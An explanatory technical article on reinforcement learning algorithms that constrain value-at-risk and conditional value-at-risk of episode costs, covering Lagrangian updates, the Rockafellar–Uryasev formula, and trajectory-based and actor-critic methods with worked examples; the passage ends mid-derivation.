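# Policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms with value-at-risk and CVaR constraints

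## Constrained reinforcement learning, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost and a limit on it. A warehouse robot, for example, might earn reward for each parcel it delivers and incur cost for each shelf it bumps into. Most methods limit the average cost over many runs. A smaller family of algorithms instead constrains the tail, meaning the worst few per cent of runs, using two measures from finance, value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) sets out the versions on which much of the later work builds.

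### A reward and a separate cost

The setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state whose probability depends only on s and a. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, R. Many papers discount this sum by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1.

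A constrained Markov decision process also has a cost c(s, a) at each step. The episode cost Z is the sum of these costs over an episode, again possibly discounted. Both R and Z are random, because the same action can have different results and the agent may choose its actions at random.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is a concrete case. A step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe on it, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so Z is simply the number of unsafe steps. The agent has to solve

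maximise E[R] subject to E[Z] ≤ β,

where E stands for the average over episodes and β is the budget. Ray and colleagues set β to 25.

Ray and colleagues argue for a constraint over a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward, because the designer cannot know in advance which penalty produces which level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too low and may learn nothing if it is too high. With a constraint, the designer can state the budget directly.

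### Policy gradients and critics

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the methods considered here, it is a formula, usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a | s; θ) of each action a in state s. The policy parameters θ are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and the agent learns by changing them.

Policy-gradient methods estimate the direction in which a small change of θ raises the average return the most. The probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which do not. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the transition terms. What remains is

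∇E[R] = E[ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ].

The sum on the right is the score of the episode, the direction to move θ to make that episode's actions more likely. The agent runs a batch of episodes, multiplies each episode's score by its return, averages the products and moves θ in the direction of the average. It needs no model of the environment. The same method works for any number computed from a finished episode, so replacing R with Z gives the gradient of the mean cost.

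The gradient estimate is noisy because an episode of 1,000 actions yields a single return, and every action, good or bad, is credited with that return. A critic reduces this noise. It is a second learned function that estimates the future reward from a state, V(s), or from a state and action, Q(s, a). The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state, and it can replace R in the formula. Methods that train a policy and a critic together are called actor-critic methods. In constrained problems, they commonly use two critics, one for reward and one for cost, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes.

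### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Gradient steps on the return alone would ignore the budget. The usual remedy folds the constraint into the objective. Written as a minimisation, the Lagrangian of the mean-cost problem is

L(θ, λ) = −E[R] + λ (E[Z] − β).

The agent minimises the Lagrangian L over θ, while a second update maximises it over the multiplier λ ≥ 0. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, explain why this recovers the original problem. If a policy breaks the budget, E[Z] − β is positive, and increasing λ makes L arbitrarily large. If the policy keeps within the budget, L is largest at λ = 0 (or at any λ, if the policy spends the budget exactly), and only the reward term is left. A policy that minimises L against the worst λ must therefore respect the budget.

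In practice, after each batch the algorithm adds to λ a small multiple of the amount by which the mean cost exceeded β, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative. So λ rises when the mean cost is above β and falls when it is below. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint, so a high λ at the optimum means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

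For any fixed λ, the mean-cost problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at every step, so existing code needs only small changes. This works because the constraint is on a mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Tail measures do not decompose over steps in this way.

The policy and multiplier updates can cause oscillation. Suppose a robot starts at 60 unsafe steps per episode with a budget of 25. The multiplier λ grows after every batch, even as the number of unsafe steps falls through 50, 40 and 30. By the time the number reaches 25, λ is often too large, so the policy becomes overcautious, λ shrinks, and the number rises again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this oscillation as a serious problem with a simple method. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed using a PID controller, a tool from control engineering that responds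 to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a rival method, notes that the controller damps the oscillation but adds settings to tune. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, in tests with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of these settings kept the constrained quantities steadily near their limits.

### Three methods that limit the mean cost

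PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and CPO are the standard points of comparison for tail-constrained algorithms.

PPO-Lagrangian modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that clips its objective to remove the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value. It replaces PPO's reward advantage with the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. SAC-Lagrangian makes a similar change to soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses experience from earlier policies and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied.

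*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, an algorithm that solves a constrained problem at each update instead of keeping a running multiplier. It looks for the policy with the largest predicted gain in reward among those whose predicted mean cost is within the budget and that lie within a set distance δ of the old policy (a "trust region"). Achiam and colleagues prove that the mean cost after an exact update exceeds the budget by at most √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the new policy's largest absolute expected cost advantage in any state. This bound is loose, since with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it permits an overshoot of 1,400 times ε.

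On Safety Gym, the simpler Lagrangian approach satisfied the constraints far better than CPO. Ray and colleagues trained each method on 18 tasks with three random seeds per task, and scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. PPO-Lagrangian finished with a return of 0.24 and a constraint violation of 0.026. CPO had a much higher return, 0.784, but its constraint violation was 0.593, more than half that of unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and note that their finding contradicts the original CPO paper. They tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn against treating the scores as the best these algorithms can achieve.

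The Lagrangian versions of PPO and SAC, which serve as mean-cost baselines, are simplified from an earlier method that constrained CVaR. According to Sootla and colleagues, Ray and colleagues were the first to implement them, largely following the algorithm of Chow and colleagues but replacing its CVaR constraint with one on the average cost.

### What a limit on the mean lets through

A policy with an episode cost of 100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 5, well inside a budget of 25. A policy with a cost of exactly 5 in every episode has the same mean, so a mean-cost constraint does not distinguish between them. Even if the cost of the rare bad episodes rose to 500, the mean would only just reach 25. Such rare, high costs may be quite acceptable if they represent wear on a motor, which averages out over the motor's life, but much less so if 100 unsafe steps in a row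 mean a robot is pinning somebody against a wall.

Tail measures use a confidence level α, the share of episodes outside the tail. With α = 0.95, the tail is the worst 5% of episodes.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest cost level z such that the episode cost stays at or below z with probability at least α. For the policy above, VaR at α = 0.95 is 0, because 95% of its episodes cost nothing. At α = 0.96, VaR is 100. VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how large the costs beyond that point are, so multiplying the cost of the bad episodes by ten would leave VaR at α = 0.95 at 0.

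Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α fraction of episodes. If 5% of a policy's episodes have an average cost of 100 and the rest have no cost, its CVaR at α = 0.95 is 100, which violates a CVaR limit of 25. At α = 0.90, half of the worst 10% of episodes have no cost, so CVaR is 50.

Ten equally likely episode costs make a better worked example:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 20, 40.

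The mean of the ten costs is 8.8. At α = 0.8, VaR is 7, since eight of the costs are 7 or less. CVaR is the average of the two largest, (20 + 40)/2 = 30. If the largest cost were 400 instead of 40, VaR would still be 7, but CVaR would be 210.

Many texts define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions but not here. That average is (7 + 20 + 40)/3, or about 22.3, but those three costs make up 30% of the distribution and the tail is only 20%. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that one may have to split a single outcome between the tail and the rest. At α = 0.75, the tail holds two and a half of the ten costs (40, 20 and half of the 7), so CVaR is (40 + 20 + 3.5)/2.5 = 25.4.

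CVaR also never assigns a total more risk than the sum of its parts, whereas VaR can. Suppose an episode has two independent hazards, each with a 4% chance of adding a cost of 100. At α = 0.95, the VaR of each hazard alone is 0, but the VaR of the total is 100 because the chance that at least one occurs is 7.84%. The CVaR is 80 for each hazard and 103.2 for the total, which is less than the sum of 160. A risk measure with this property and a few other natural ones is called coherent.

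Sarykalin and colleagues observe that estimates of VaR are statistically more stable than those of CVaR, and that CVaR can mislead when the extreme tail is modelled badly. An algorithm that learns from sampled episodes faces a similar problem, because few of those episodes fall in the tail. In Safety Gym, for example, Ray and colleagues updated the two simpler robots on batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so the worst 5% of each batch would be only one and a half episodes.

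### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

By its definition CVaR is awkward to optimise. One would first have to find VaR and then average beyond it, and VaR moves every time the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed the difficulty with a formula they developed for investment portfolios:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) }.

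Here (Z − ν)⁺ is the excess of the episode cost over ν, or zero if there is none. The auxiliary number ν is a trial value for the start of the tail. For the ten costs at α = 0.8, the expression in braces evaluates as follows.

| ν | Average excess over ν | ν + average excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 44 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 31.5 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 30 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 30 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 35 |
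| 40 | 0 | 40 |

The minimum is 30, which is the CVaR, and every ν from 7 to 20 attains it. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of episodes with costs above ν, divided by 1 − α. The total therefore falls as ν rises while more than 1 − α of the episodes have costs above ν, and increases once fewer do. When ν is between 7 and 20, exactly two costs in ten lie above it, so the two changes cancel and the total stays constant.

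Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the curve is convex in ν, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. They also prove that the minimising values form an interval with VaR at its left end. Their proof assumes a continuous distribution. Their sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers distributions with jumps, such as the one in the ten-cost example. When costs are continuous, the interval is typically a single point, so Chow and colleagues equate the best ν with VaR.

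At any fixed ν, the formula contains only an ordinary average, which a learning algorithm can estimate from a batch of episodes without sorting them or knowing VaR. The excess (Z − ν)⁺ is also computed from a finished episode, so the score-function gradient estimator applies to it.

The formula also suits constraints. Every ν gives a value at or above the true CVaR, and setting ν to VaR gives CVaR exactly. CVaR is therefore at most β if and only if some ν makes the expression at most β. Chow and colleagues use this equivalence to replace the CVaR constraint with a joint search over θ and ν, so their Lagrangian has three unknowns to learn: θ, ν and λ.

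### The two constrained problems

The CVaR-constrained problem is

maximise E[R] subject to CVaR of Z at level α ≤ β.

The chance-constrained problem limits how often a large cost occurs and leaves its size open:

maximise E[R] subject to P(Z > z) ≤ 1 − α,

for some threshold z. This is the same as requiring that VaR at level α be no more than z. Since CVaR is never below VaR, a policy that satisfies the first problem with budget β also satisfies the second with threshold β. The reverse fails. The policy with a cost of 100 in 5% of episodes passes the chance constraint at α = 0.95 for any threshold from 0 upwards, and it would still pass if the 100 were a million.

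Neither value-at-risk nor CVaR is necessary in the common situation where only a single failure event matters. The designer can assign a cost of 1 to entering the failure state and end the episode there. The undiscounted mean cost is then the probability of failure, so a mean-cost constraint limits that probability directly. CVaR is worth its extra complexity when bad episodes differ in severity.

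Chow and colleagues discount costs in the CVaR problem, which they relate to finance and marketing, but not in the chance-constrained problem, because they argue that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start.

Notation varies between papers. Here α is the confidence level, so a larger α means a smaller and more extreme tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev call the confidence level β and use α for the cost threshold. Chow and colleagues use α for the confidence level in the CVaR problem, but for the cost threshold in the chance-constrained problem, where β is the permitted probability. They also describe CVaR as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, although their formula divides by 1 − α. Ray and colleagues repeat the α-fraction wording, and Kushwaha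 and colleagues write of the worst α% of cases. The divisor in the formula is the safest guide, because it is always the size of the tail. Confusing the confidence level with the tail size can make the constraint nearly ineffective. For the ten costs, reading α = 0.8 as the tail size means averaging the worst eight instead of the worst two, which gives 10.9, barely more than the mean, instead of 30.

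## The trajectory-based algorithm and its three updates

The simplest algorithm of Chow and colleagues runs a batch of complete episodes with the current policy, then takes one small step in each of three unknowns: the policy parameters θ, the VaR variable ν and the multiplier λ. It uses each episode's return R, cost Z and score S.

### The three gradients

With the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression in place of the mean cost, the Lagrangian is

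L(θ, ν, λ) = −E[R] + λ ( ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − β ).

Chow and colleagues have the agent minimise an expected cost V, which corresponds to −E[R] here. The algorithm uses gradient descent in θ and ν and gradient ascent in λ.

The gradient in λ is the simplest, because λ only multiplies the bracket:

∂L/∂λ = ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − β.

If ν equals VaR, this is CVaR minus the budget. A badly placed ν can only overstate the violation.

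In ν, the excess of a single episode has slope −1 if its cost is above ν and 0 if it is below, which gives

∂L/∂ν = λ ( 1 − P(Z ≥ ν) / (1 − α) ).

The excess has a kink at Z = ν, where any slope between −1 and 0 is a valid subgradient. Chow and colleagues choose −1, which is why the formula has ≥ and not >. The choice matters when costs are whole numbers, such as counts of unsafe steps, because many episodes can then have a cost of exactly ν.

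For θ, the score-function estimator applied to the return and the excess gives

∇L = E[ S × ( −R + λ (Z − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) ) ],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. A change of policy also moves VaR, but the formula has no term for that, because ν is a variable in its own right. Nothing is lost by this. Once ν has reached its best value, L is flat in ν, and the missing term would be zero.

### The updates from one batch

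Suppose the batch has N episodes, with returns Rⱼ, costs Zⱼ and scores Sⱼ. Replacing each expectation by a batch average gives

ν ← ν − a₃ λ ( 1 − (share of episodes with Zⱼ ≥ ν) / (1 − α) )

θ ← θ + a₂ × average of Sⱼ ( Rⱼ − λ (Zⱼ − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) )

λ ← λ + a₁ ( ν + (average of (Zⱼ − ν)⁺) / (1 − α) − β ).

All three updates use the values of ν, θ and λ from before the iteration. The θ-update is an ordinary policy-gradient step, except that each episode's return is reduced by a penalty. The penalty is zero when the episode's cost is at most ν, and above ν it grows by λ/(1 − α) per unit of cost, or 20λ at α = 0.95.

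The step sizes a₁, a₂ and a₃ shrink over time at different rates, so that ν moves on the fastest timescale, θ on the middle one and λ on the slowest. Finding ν for a given policy is quick because it is a one-dimensional convex problem, so the policy updates can use a nearly correct tail boundary. The slower λ updates then use a policy that has had time to adapt to the current λ.

The estimates are unbiased for any batch size N, even a single episode, meaning that on average they equal the true gradients (or, for ν, a valid subgradient) of L at the current θ, ν and λ. Chow and colleagues regard this as the algorithm's main novelty. Estimates from a small batch are still very noisy, and they set N to 500,000 or more in their experiments.

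Because the ν-update is multiplied by λ, ν stops changing when the constraint is slack and λ has fallen to 0, even though the policy and its VaR may continue to change. The λ-update then uses an outdated ν. A wrong ν can only overstate CVaR, so on average, the worst that can happen is that λ rises unnecessarily, which makes ν start changing again.

### One iteration on ten episodes

The ten costs used earlier (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 20 and 40) can serve as a batch. Let α = 0.8 and β = 25, and suppose the algorithm has reached ν = 5 and λ = 2.

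Five of the ten episodes cost 5 or more, so the ν-gradient is 2 × (1 − 0.5/0.2) = −3. The update raises ν because half the episodes are at or above it, and it should mark off only the worst 20%.

The average excess over 5 is 5.3, so the λ-gradient is 5 + 5.3/0.2 − 25 = +6.5, and λ rises. The true CVaR of 30 exceeds the budget by 5, and the remaining 1.5 of the gradient comes from the misplaced ν. A mean-cost constraint with the same budget would lower λ, because the mean cost is only 8.8.

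The θ-update subtracts the following penalties from the returns. The last column gives the penalties under a mean-cost Lagrangian with the same λ.

| Episode cost | CVaR penalty, λ(Z − ν)⁺/(1 − α) | Mean-cost penalty, λZ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 to 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 7 | 20 | 14 |
| 20 | 150 | 40 |
| 40 | 350 | 80 |

The episode that cost 40 has a penalty of 350 instead of 80. Part of this difference is only scale, since λ would settle at different values in the two problems. Shares of the total penalty are a fairer comparison. The two worst episodes account for 94% of it under the CVaR constraint, against 68% under the mean-cost constraint. Reducing a cost of 4 to 3 would not lower the CVaR penalty.

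If the same ten costs recurred at every iteration, with λ held at 2 and a step size of 0.5, ν would move from 5 to 6.5, then to 7 and to 7.5. It would stop there because exactly two of the ten episodes cost more than 7.5. The penalties would then be 125 and 325 for the two worst episodes and zero for the other eight, and the λ-gradient would be exactly 5, the true violation.

### Bounds on the variables and the doubling of λ's limit

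After each step, the algorithm moves any variable that has left its permitted range back to the nearest point inside it. The convergence proof depends on this operation, called a projection.

The designer chooses a bounded convex set as the range for θ. In their first experiment, Chow and colleagues kept every component of θ between −20 and 20. The range for ν runs from −D/(1 − γ) to D/(1 − γ), where D is the largest possible size of a single step's cost. No discounted episode cost can fall outside this interval, so VaR always lies within it. If D = 1 and γ = 0.99, the interval runs from −100 to 100.

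The projection keeps λ between 0 and an upper limit λmax, which can cause a problem if λmax is too low. Suppose λmax is 10, but the policy stays within the budget only once λ reaches 30. Then λ rises to 10 and stays there, because the projection undoes every further increase. The algorithm converges with the constraint still violated, at what Chow and colleagues call a spurious fixed point.

Their remedy is to check λ once the updates have settled. If it is within a small tolerance of λmax, the algorithm doubles λmax and runs the updates again. In the example, the limit would go from 10 to 20 and then to 40, and λ could settle at 30. Chow and colleagues argue that the required λ is finite if some policy can satisfy the constraint, so the doubling eventually ends. This argument is weaker for a policy that can get stuck. If every small change of θ makes the tail worse, a higher λ only holds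 the policy more firmly in place, and the limit can go on doubling even though a safe policy exists elsewhere. In practice the limit can start high, and Chow and colleagues set it to 5,000 in both experiments.

### Where the updates came from

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) had already published the three updates and the doubling rule in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, but for a narrower problem in which one cost is both the objective and the constrained quantity. The agent minimises E[Z] while keeping the CVaR of Z within β, so the θ-update weights each score by Z + λ(Z − ν)⁺/(1 − α). In the worked example, the worst episode would have a weight of 390, the sum of its own cost of 40 and the penalty of 350. This formulation suits a buyer who wants a low average price and no disastrous one, but not a warehouse robot, whose deliveries and collisions have no common unit. The later paper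 uses separate costs for the objective and the constraint, and adds the chance constraint.

Vivek Borkar and Rahul Jain had already presented a version of the constrained problem with a fixed number of steps, at a conference in 2010 and in the journal article *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2014). They proposed an offline iterative algorithm and sketched a learning variant with two timescales that converges to the optimal policy, whereas Chow and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum. However, Borkar and Jain required the cost of a single step to be separable, meaning that it splits into parts that depend on different variables. Their method also used dynamic programming over a state that includes the total accumulated so far, which is practical only for small problems.

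Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, approached the tail from another direction. They differentiated CVaR itself, without an auxiliary variable. They worked with rewards, where the bad tail is the low end. For costs, their formula becomes

∇CVaR = E[ S × (Z − VaR) | Z ≥ VaR ],

an average over tail episodes only. The derivation has two steps. Let f(z) be the probability density of the episode cost, which depends on θ. The tail always holds a probability of 1 − α, so the derivative of that probability is zero:

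∫ ∇f(z) dz − f(VaR) ∇VaR = 0,

where the integral runs over costs above VaR. CVaR is the integral of z f(z) over the same range, divided by 1 − α. Its derivative is

( ∫ z ∇f(z) dz − VaR × f(VaR) ∇VaR ) / (1 − α).

Substituting the first equation into the second eliminates the unknown ∇VaR and gives ∫ (z − VaR) ∇f(z) dz / (1 − α). Since ∇f = f ∇log f, this is the average of (z − VaR) ∇log f(z) over the tail. The density of the cost is rarely available, so Tamar and colleagues extend the result to the probability of the whole episode, whose log-gradient is the score S.

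Subtracting any constant from the return leaves the gradient of a mean unchanged, because the average score is zero. In the CVaR gradient the constant has to be VaR, because the scores of the tail episodes alone do not average to zero. In the example of the ten costs, if a change of policy makes the episode with a cost of 40 slightly rarer, episodes with a cost of 7 fill the gap, because the tail still has to contain the worst 20%. The reduction in cost is therefore 33 per unit of probability, not 40. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary policy gradient to only the worst episodes of a batch can give an arbitrarily large error.

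When ν equals VaR and costs are continuous, Tamar and colleagues' gradient matches the cost part of Chow and colleagues' θ-gradient. The two methods differ in how they find VaR. Tamar and colleagues estimate it from the sorted costs of the current batch, which introduces a bias of order 1/√N, so the batches must grow for the algorithm to converge. Chow and colleagues carry ν over from earlier batches, which permits a fixed batch size, but their ν lags behind a changing policy.

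Chow and Ghavamzadeh objected that Tamar and colleagues' estimate of VaR was biased, that their method covered only continuous costs and that it had no convergence proof. The last objection concerned the first preprint, and the later version contains a proof. Tamar and colleagues replied that in multi-timescale methods generally, the slowest step size determines the overall speed, whereas their own algorithm needs only one step size. However, their algorithm has an easier task, since it optimises CVaR alone. They describe the extension to a constraint as straightforward, but adding a learned multiplier would normally bring back a second timescale.

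### Separate recursions for VaR and CVaR

Prashanth (2018), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, treats the constrained problem for undiscounted episodes that end in a terminal state. Unlike Borkar and Jain, Prashanth does not need separable costs. The first of the paper's two algorithms, PG-CVaR-SA, runs one episode per iteration and maintains an estimate ψ of CVaR as well as the estimate ν of VaR:

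ν ← ν − b₁ ( 1 − 1[Z ≥ ν] / (1 − α) )

ψ ← ψ + b₂ ( ν + (Z − ν)⁺ / (1 − α) − ψ ),

where 1[Z ≥ ν] is 1 if the episode cost is at least ν and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.8, an episode below ν lowers ν by one step, and an episode at or above ν raises it by four. The two effects balance when four episodes in five fall below ν, as they should at VaR. The second recursion is a running average. With ν = 7, the eight cheapest of the ten episodes each contribute 7, while the two others contribute 72 and 172. The average is 30, which is the CVaR.

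The λ-update then uses ψ − β. The algorithm has four timescales, with ν the fastest, followed by ψ, θ and λ. Compared with the algorithm of Chow and colleagues, the additional recursion gives λ a smoother signal, and ν continues to track VaR when λ is zero. The additional recursion also requires choosing another step-size schedule.

The second algorithm, PG-CVaR-mB, replaces the two fast recursions with averages over a batch, leaving only two timescales, for θ and λ. Its batch size grows in proportion to nᵟ, where n is the iteration number and δ is positive. With δ = 0.5, the batch at iteration 10,000 is a hundred times the size of the first. Prashanth rules out constant batches because the estimates would remain biased, a problem Tamar and colleagues also face.

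The paper's gradient formulas and pseudocode disagree, and implementations should follow the formulas. The formula for the gradient of the objective multiplies each episode's total by that episode's own score, whereas the pseudocode of PG-CVaR-SA multiplies a running average of the totals by the score. Since the score has mean zero, its product with a number fixed in advance also has mean zero and carries no information about which actions were good. The running average includes the latest episode, but only with a weight equal to the step size, so the remaining signal fades as the steps shrink. A sign error in the printed average also reverses this signal.

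The constraint gradient has a similar fault. The formula weights a tail episode by its own cost minus VaR, whereas the pseudocode uses the running average cost minus VaR. Even a correctly computed average gives the episodes with costs of 20 and 40 the same weight. At α = 0.9 the ten costs have a VaR of 20 and a mean of 8.8, so the weight is −11.2, and the update would make the worst episodes more likely.

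In the mini-batch pseudocode, the VaR line sets the estimate to an average gradient instead of taking a step along it. With the ten costs and α = 0.8, an estimate that starts at 5 would move to −1.5, then to −4, and stay there, although the VaR is 7. The pseudocode's errors look like mistakes in transcription, not theory. Prashanth's convergence argument relies on the formulas, so it supports an algorithm that follows them but not the pseudocode as printed.

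### The shortage of tail episodes

Once ν has reached VaR, the cost part of the θ-gradient is estimated from only the few tail episodes in each batch. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which draws episodes from a distribution where bad outcomes are more common and reweights them to correct for the change. Tamar and colleagues found that it significantly improved performance in tests on Tetris.

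Prashanth adds importance sampling to the constrained algorithm. The scheme requires the probability of a whole episode, including transition probabilities that a learning agent does not know, so Prashanth uses only the product of the action probabilities and leaves open whether the resulting algorithm converges. Chow and colleagues list importance sampling as future work.

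## The actor-critic version and the running cost it must remember

The trajectory-based algorithm's gradient estimates are noisy, so Chow and colleagues add two actor-critic algorithms that update the policy after every step. An ordinary critic predicts future cost from the current state alone. Under a CVaR constraint, the critic and the policy also need the cost accumulated so far in the episode, because the effect of a further cost on CVaR depends on it.

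### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose a delivery robot first crosses a crowded hall, incurring a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability whatever it does. It then chooses between a slow route, with a reward of 1 and no cost, and a fast route, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 10. The CVaR limit is β = 10 at α = 0.9.

| Choice at the junction | Episode cost | CVaR | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
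| Always slow | 0 or 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Always fast | 10 or 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Fast if the hall cost 0, slow if it cost 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

A policy that depends only on the junction cannot make the choice in the last row. Randomising does not help. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, the episode cost is 20 in a fraction p/2 of episodes, and CVaR exceeds 10 for any p above zero. The best policy without memory therefore earns 1, half as much as the policy with memory.

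Under a mean-cost constraint with the same budget, memory would not help. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the junction has a mean cost of 10 and an average reward of 2, the same as the robot that remembers. The fast route adds 10 to the episode cost after either kind of crossing, and the mean weights every unit of cost equally. The excess (Z − ν)⁺ counts only cost above ν, so with ν = 10 the fast route adds nothing to it after a free crossing and 10 after a costly one.

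Critics normally learn through the Bellman equation, which assumes that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, show by example that this fails for CVaR when policies depend only on the current state. At each of two steps, their agent can wait for free, with a 50% chance of landing in a state that costs 1 per step, or pay 0.5 to move to a safe state. With α = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.4, waiting twice has a CVaR of 0.4. So does waiting once and then paying, because the worst half of the episodes are those in which the first wait led to the costly state. Both plans are optimal over two steps, but paying is not optimal for the second step alone, where it has a CVaR of 0.5 and waiting has a CVaR of 0.

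### Why the accumulated cost is enough

Bäuerle and Ott prove that the agent needs to know only the current state and ν minus the costs so far. They start from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and swap the order of the minimisations over policies and over ν. For each fixed ν, the problem is then to minimise the average excess E[(Z − ν)⁺]. If two histories end in the same state with the same amount of ν left, any future sequence of costs is equally likely after both and produces the same excess, so no other detail of the past can improve the decision. The problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once the state includes the amount left.

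*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the construction to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. It also presents a small test problem in which every policy that sees only the current state is provably suboptimal. The paper's algorithms learned the optimal policy there.

An optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem may have to randomise. Chow and colleagues claim that some optimal policy never does, but they cite Bäuerle and Ott, who minimise CVaR rather than constrain it. Suppose one action has reward 0 and cost 0, another has reward 1 and cost 10, and CVaR at α = 0.9 may not exceed 5. The only deterministic policy within the limit earns nothing. Taking the second action 5% of the time gives a CVaR of exactly 5 and an average reward of 0.05. The agent still needs to remember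 only the accumulated cost, because for a fixed ν the CVaR constraint is a mean-cost constraint on the enlarged process. The mistaken claim does little harm in practice, because policy-gradient methods learn randomised policies.

The search for ν adds a second complication. For a fixed policy, the Rockafellar–Uryasev curve is convex in ν, but Bäuerle and Ott point out that it is generally not convex when the policy is optimized separately for each ν. They plot such curves for a gambler who starts with 5 units and bets on five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. A joint search over ν and θ can therefore stop at a ν that is only locally best.

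### The augmented process

In the notation of Chow and colleagues, x is the environment's state and s is the unspent part of the allowance ν. The augmented state is the pair (x, s). It starts at (x₀, ν), and after a step with constraint cost c the allowance becomes

s ← (s − c) / γ.

Each step also has an objective cost of −r, the negative of its reward. When the episode reaches its terminal state, the agent incurs a penalty of λ(−s)⁺/(1 − α), which is zero unless the total cost exceeds the allowance.

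In an undiscounted episode with ν = 10, λ = 2 and α = 0.95, three steps with costs of 3, 4 and 6 reduce the allowance from 10 to 7, then to 3 and to −3. The episode's total cost exceeds its initial allowance by 3, so the penalty is 2 × 3/0.05 = 120.

Dividing by γ restates the allowance in the units of the next step. Later costs count for less, so the same unspent allowance covers more of them. With γ = 0.9, the allowance in the example runs 10, 7.78, 4.20, −2.00, and the terminal penalty is 80.1, or 58.4 once discounted over three steps. Direct calculation gives the same penalty. The discounted episode cost is 3 + 3.6 + 4.86 = 11.46, which exceeds the initial allowance by 1.46, and 2 × 1.46/0.05 = 58.4.

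The total cost of an episode in the augmented process is therefore −R + λ(Z − ν)⁺/(1 − α). If V(x, s) is the expected remaining cost from (x, s), the Lagrangian is

L(θ, ν, λ) = V(x₀, ν) + λ(ν − β).

For fixed ν and λ, minimising L is now a standard reinforcement learning problem, with a policy π(a | x, s; θ) that takes the allowance s as an extra input. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that many practical CVaR methods still use policies that take only x as input, for simplicity. Some of the later deep methods do the same.

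### A late and sparse penalty

The penalty of 120 comes only at the end of the episode. The earlier costs of 3 and 4 produce no penalty when they occur, but the final cost of 6 would not have led to one without them. If ν equals the VaR at α = 0.95, about 19 in 20 episodes end with no penalty. A critic trained step by step passes information back from each state to the one before it, so in long episodes it may need many penalised runs before its predictions for early states reflect the tail.

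Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, address this by charging for overspending when it happens. In terms of costs, a step that costs c when the allowance is s incurs

λ [ (c − s)⁺ − (−s)⁺ ] / (1 − α).

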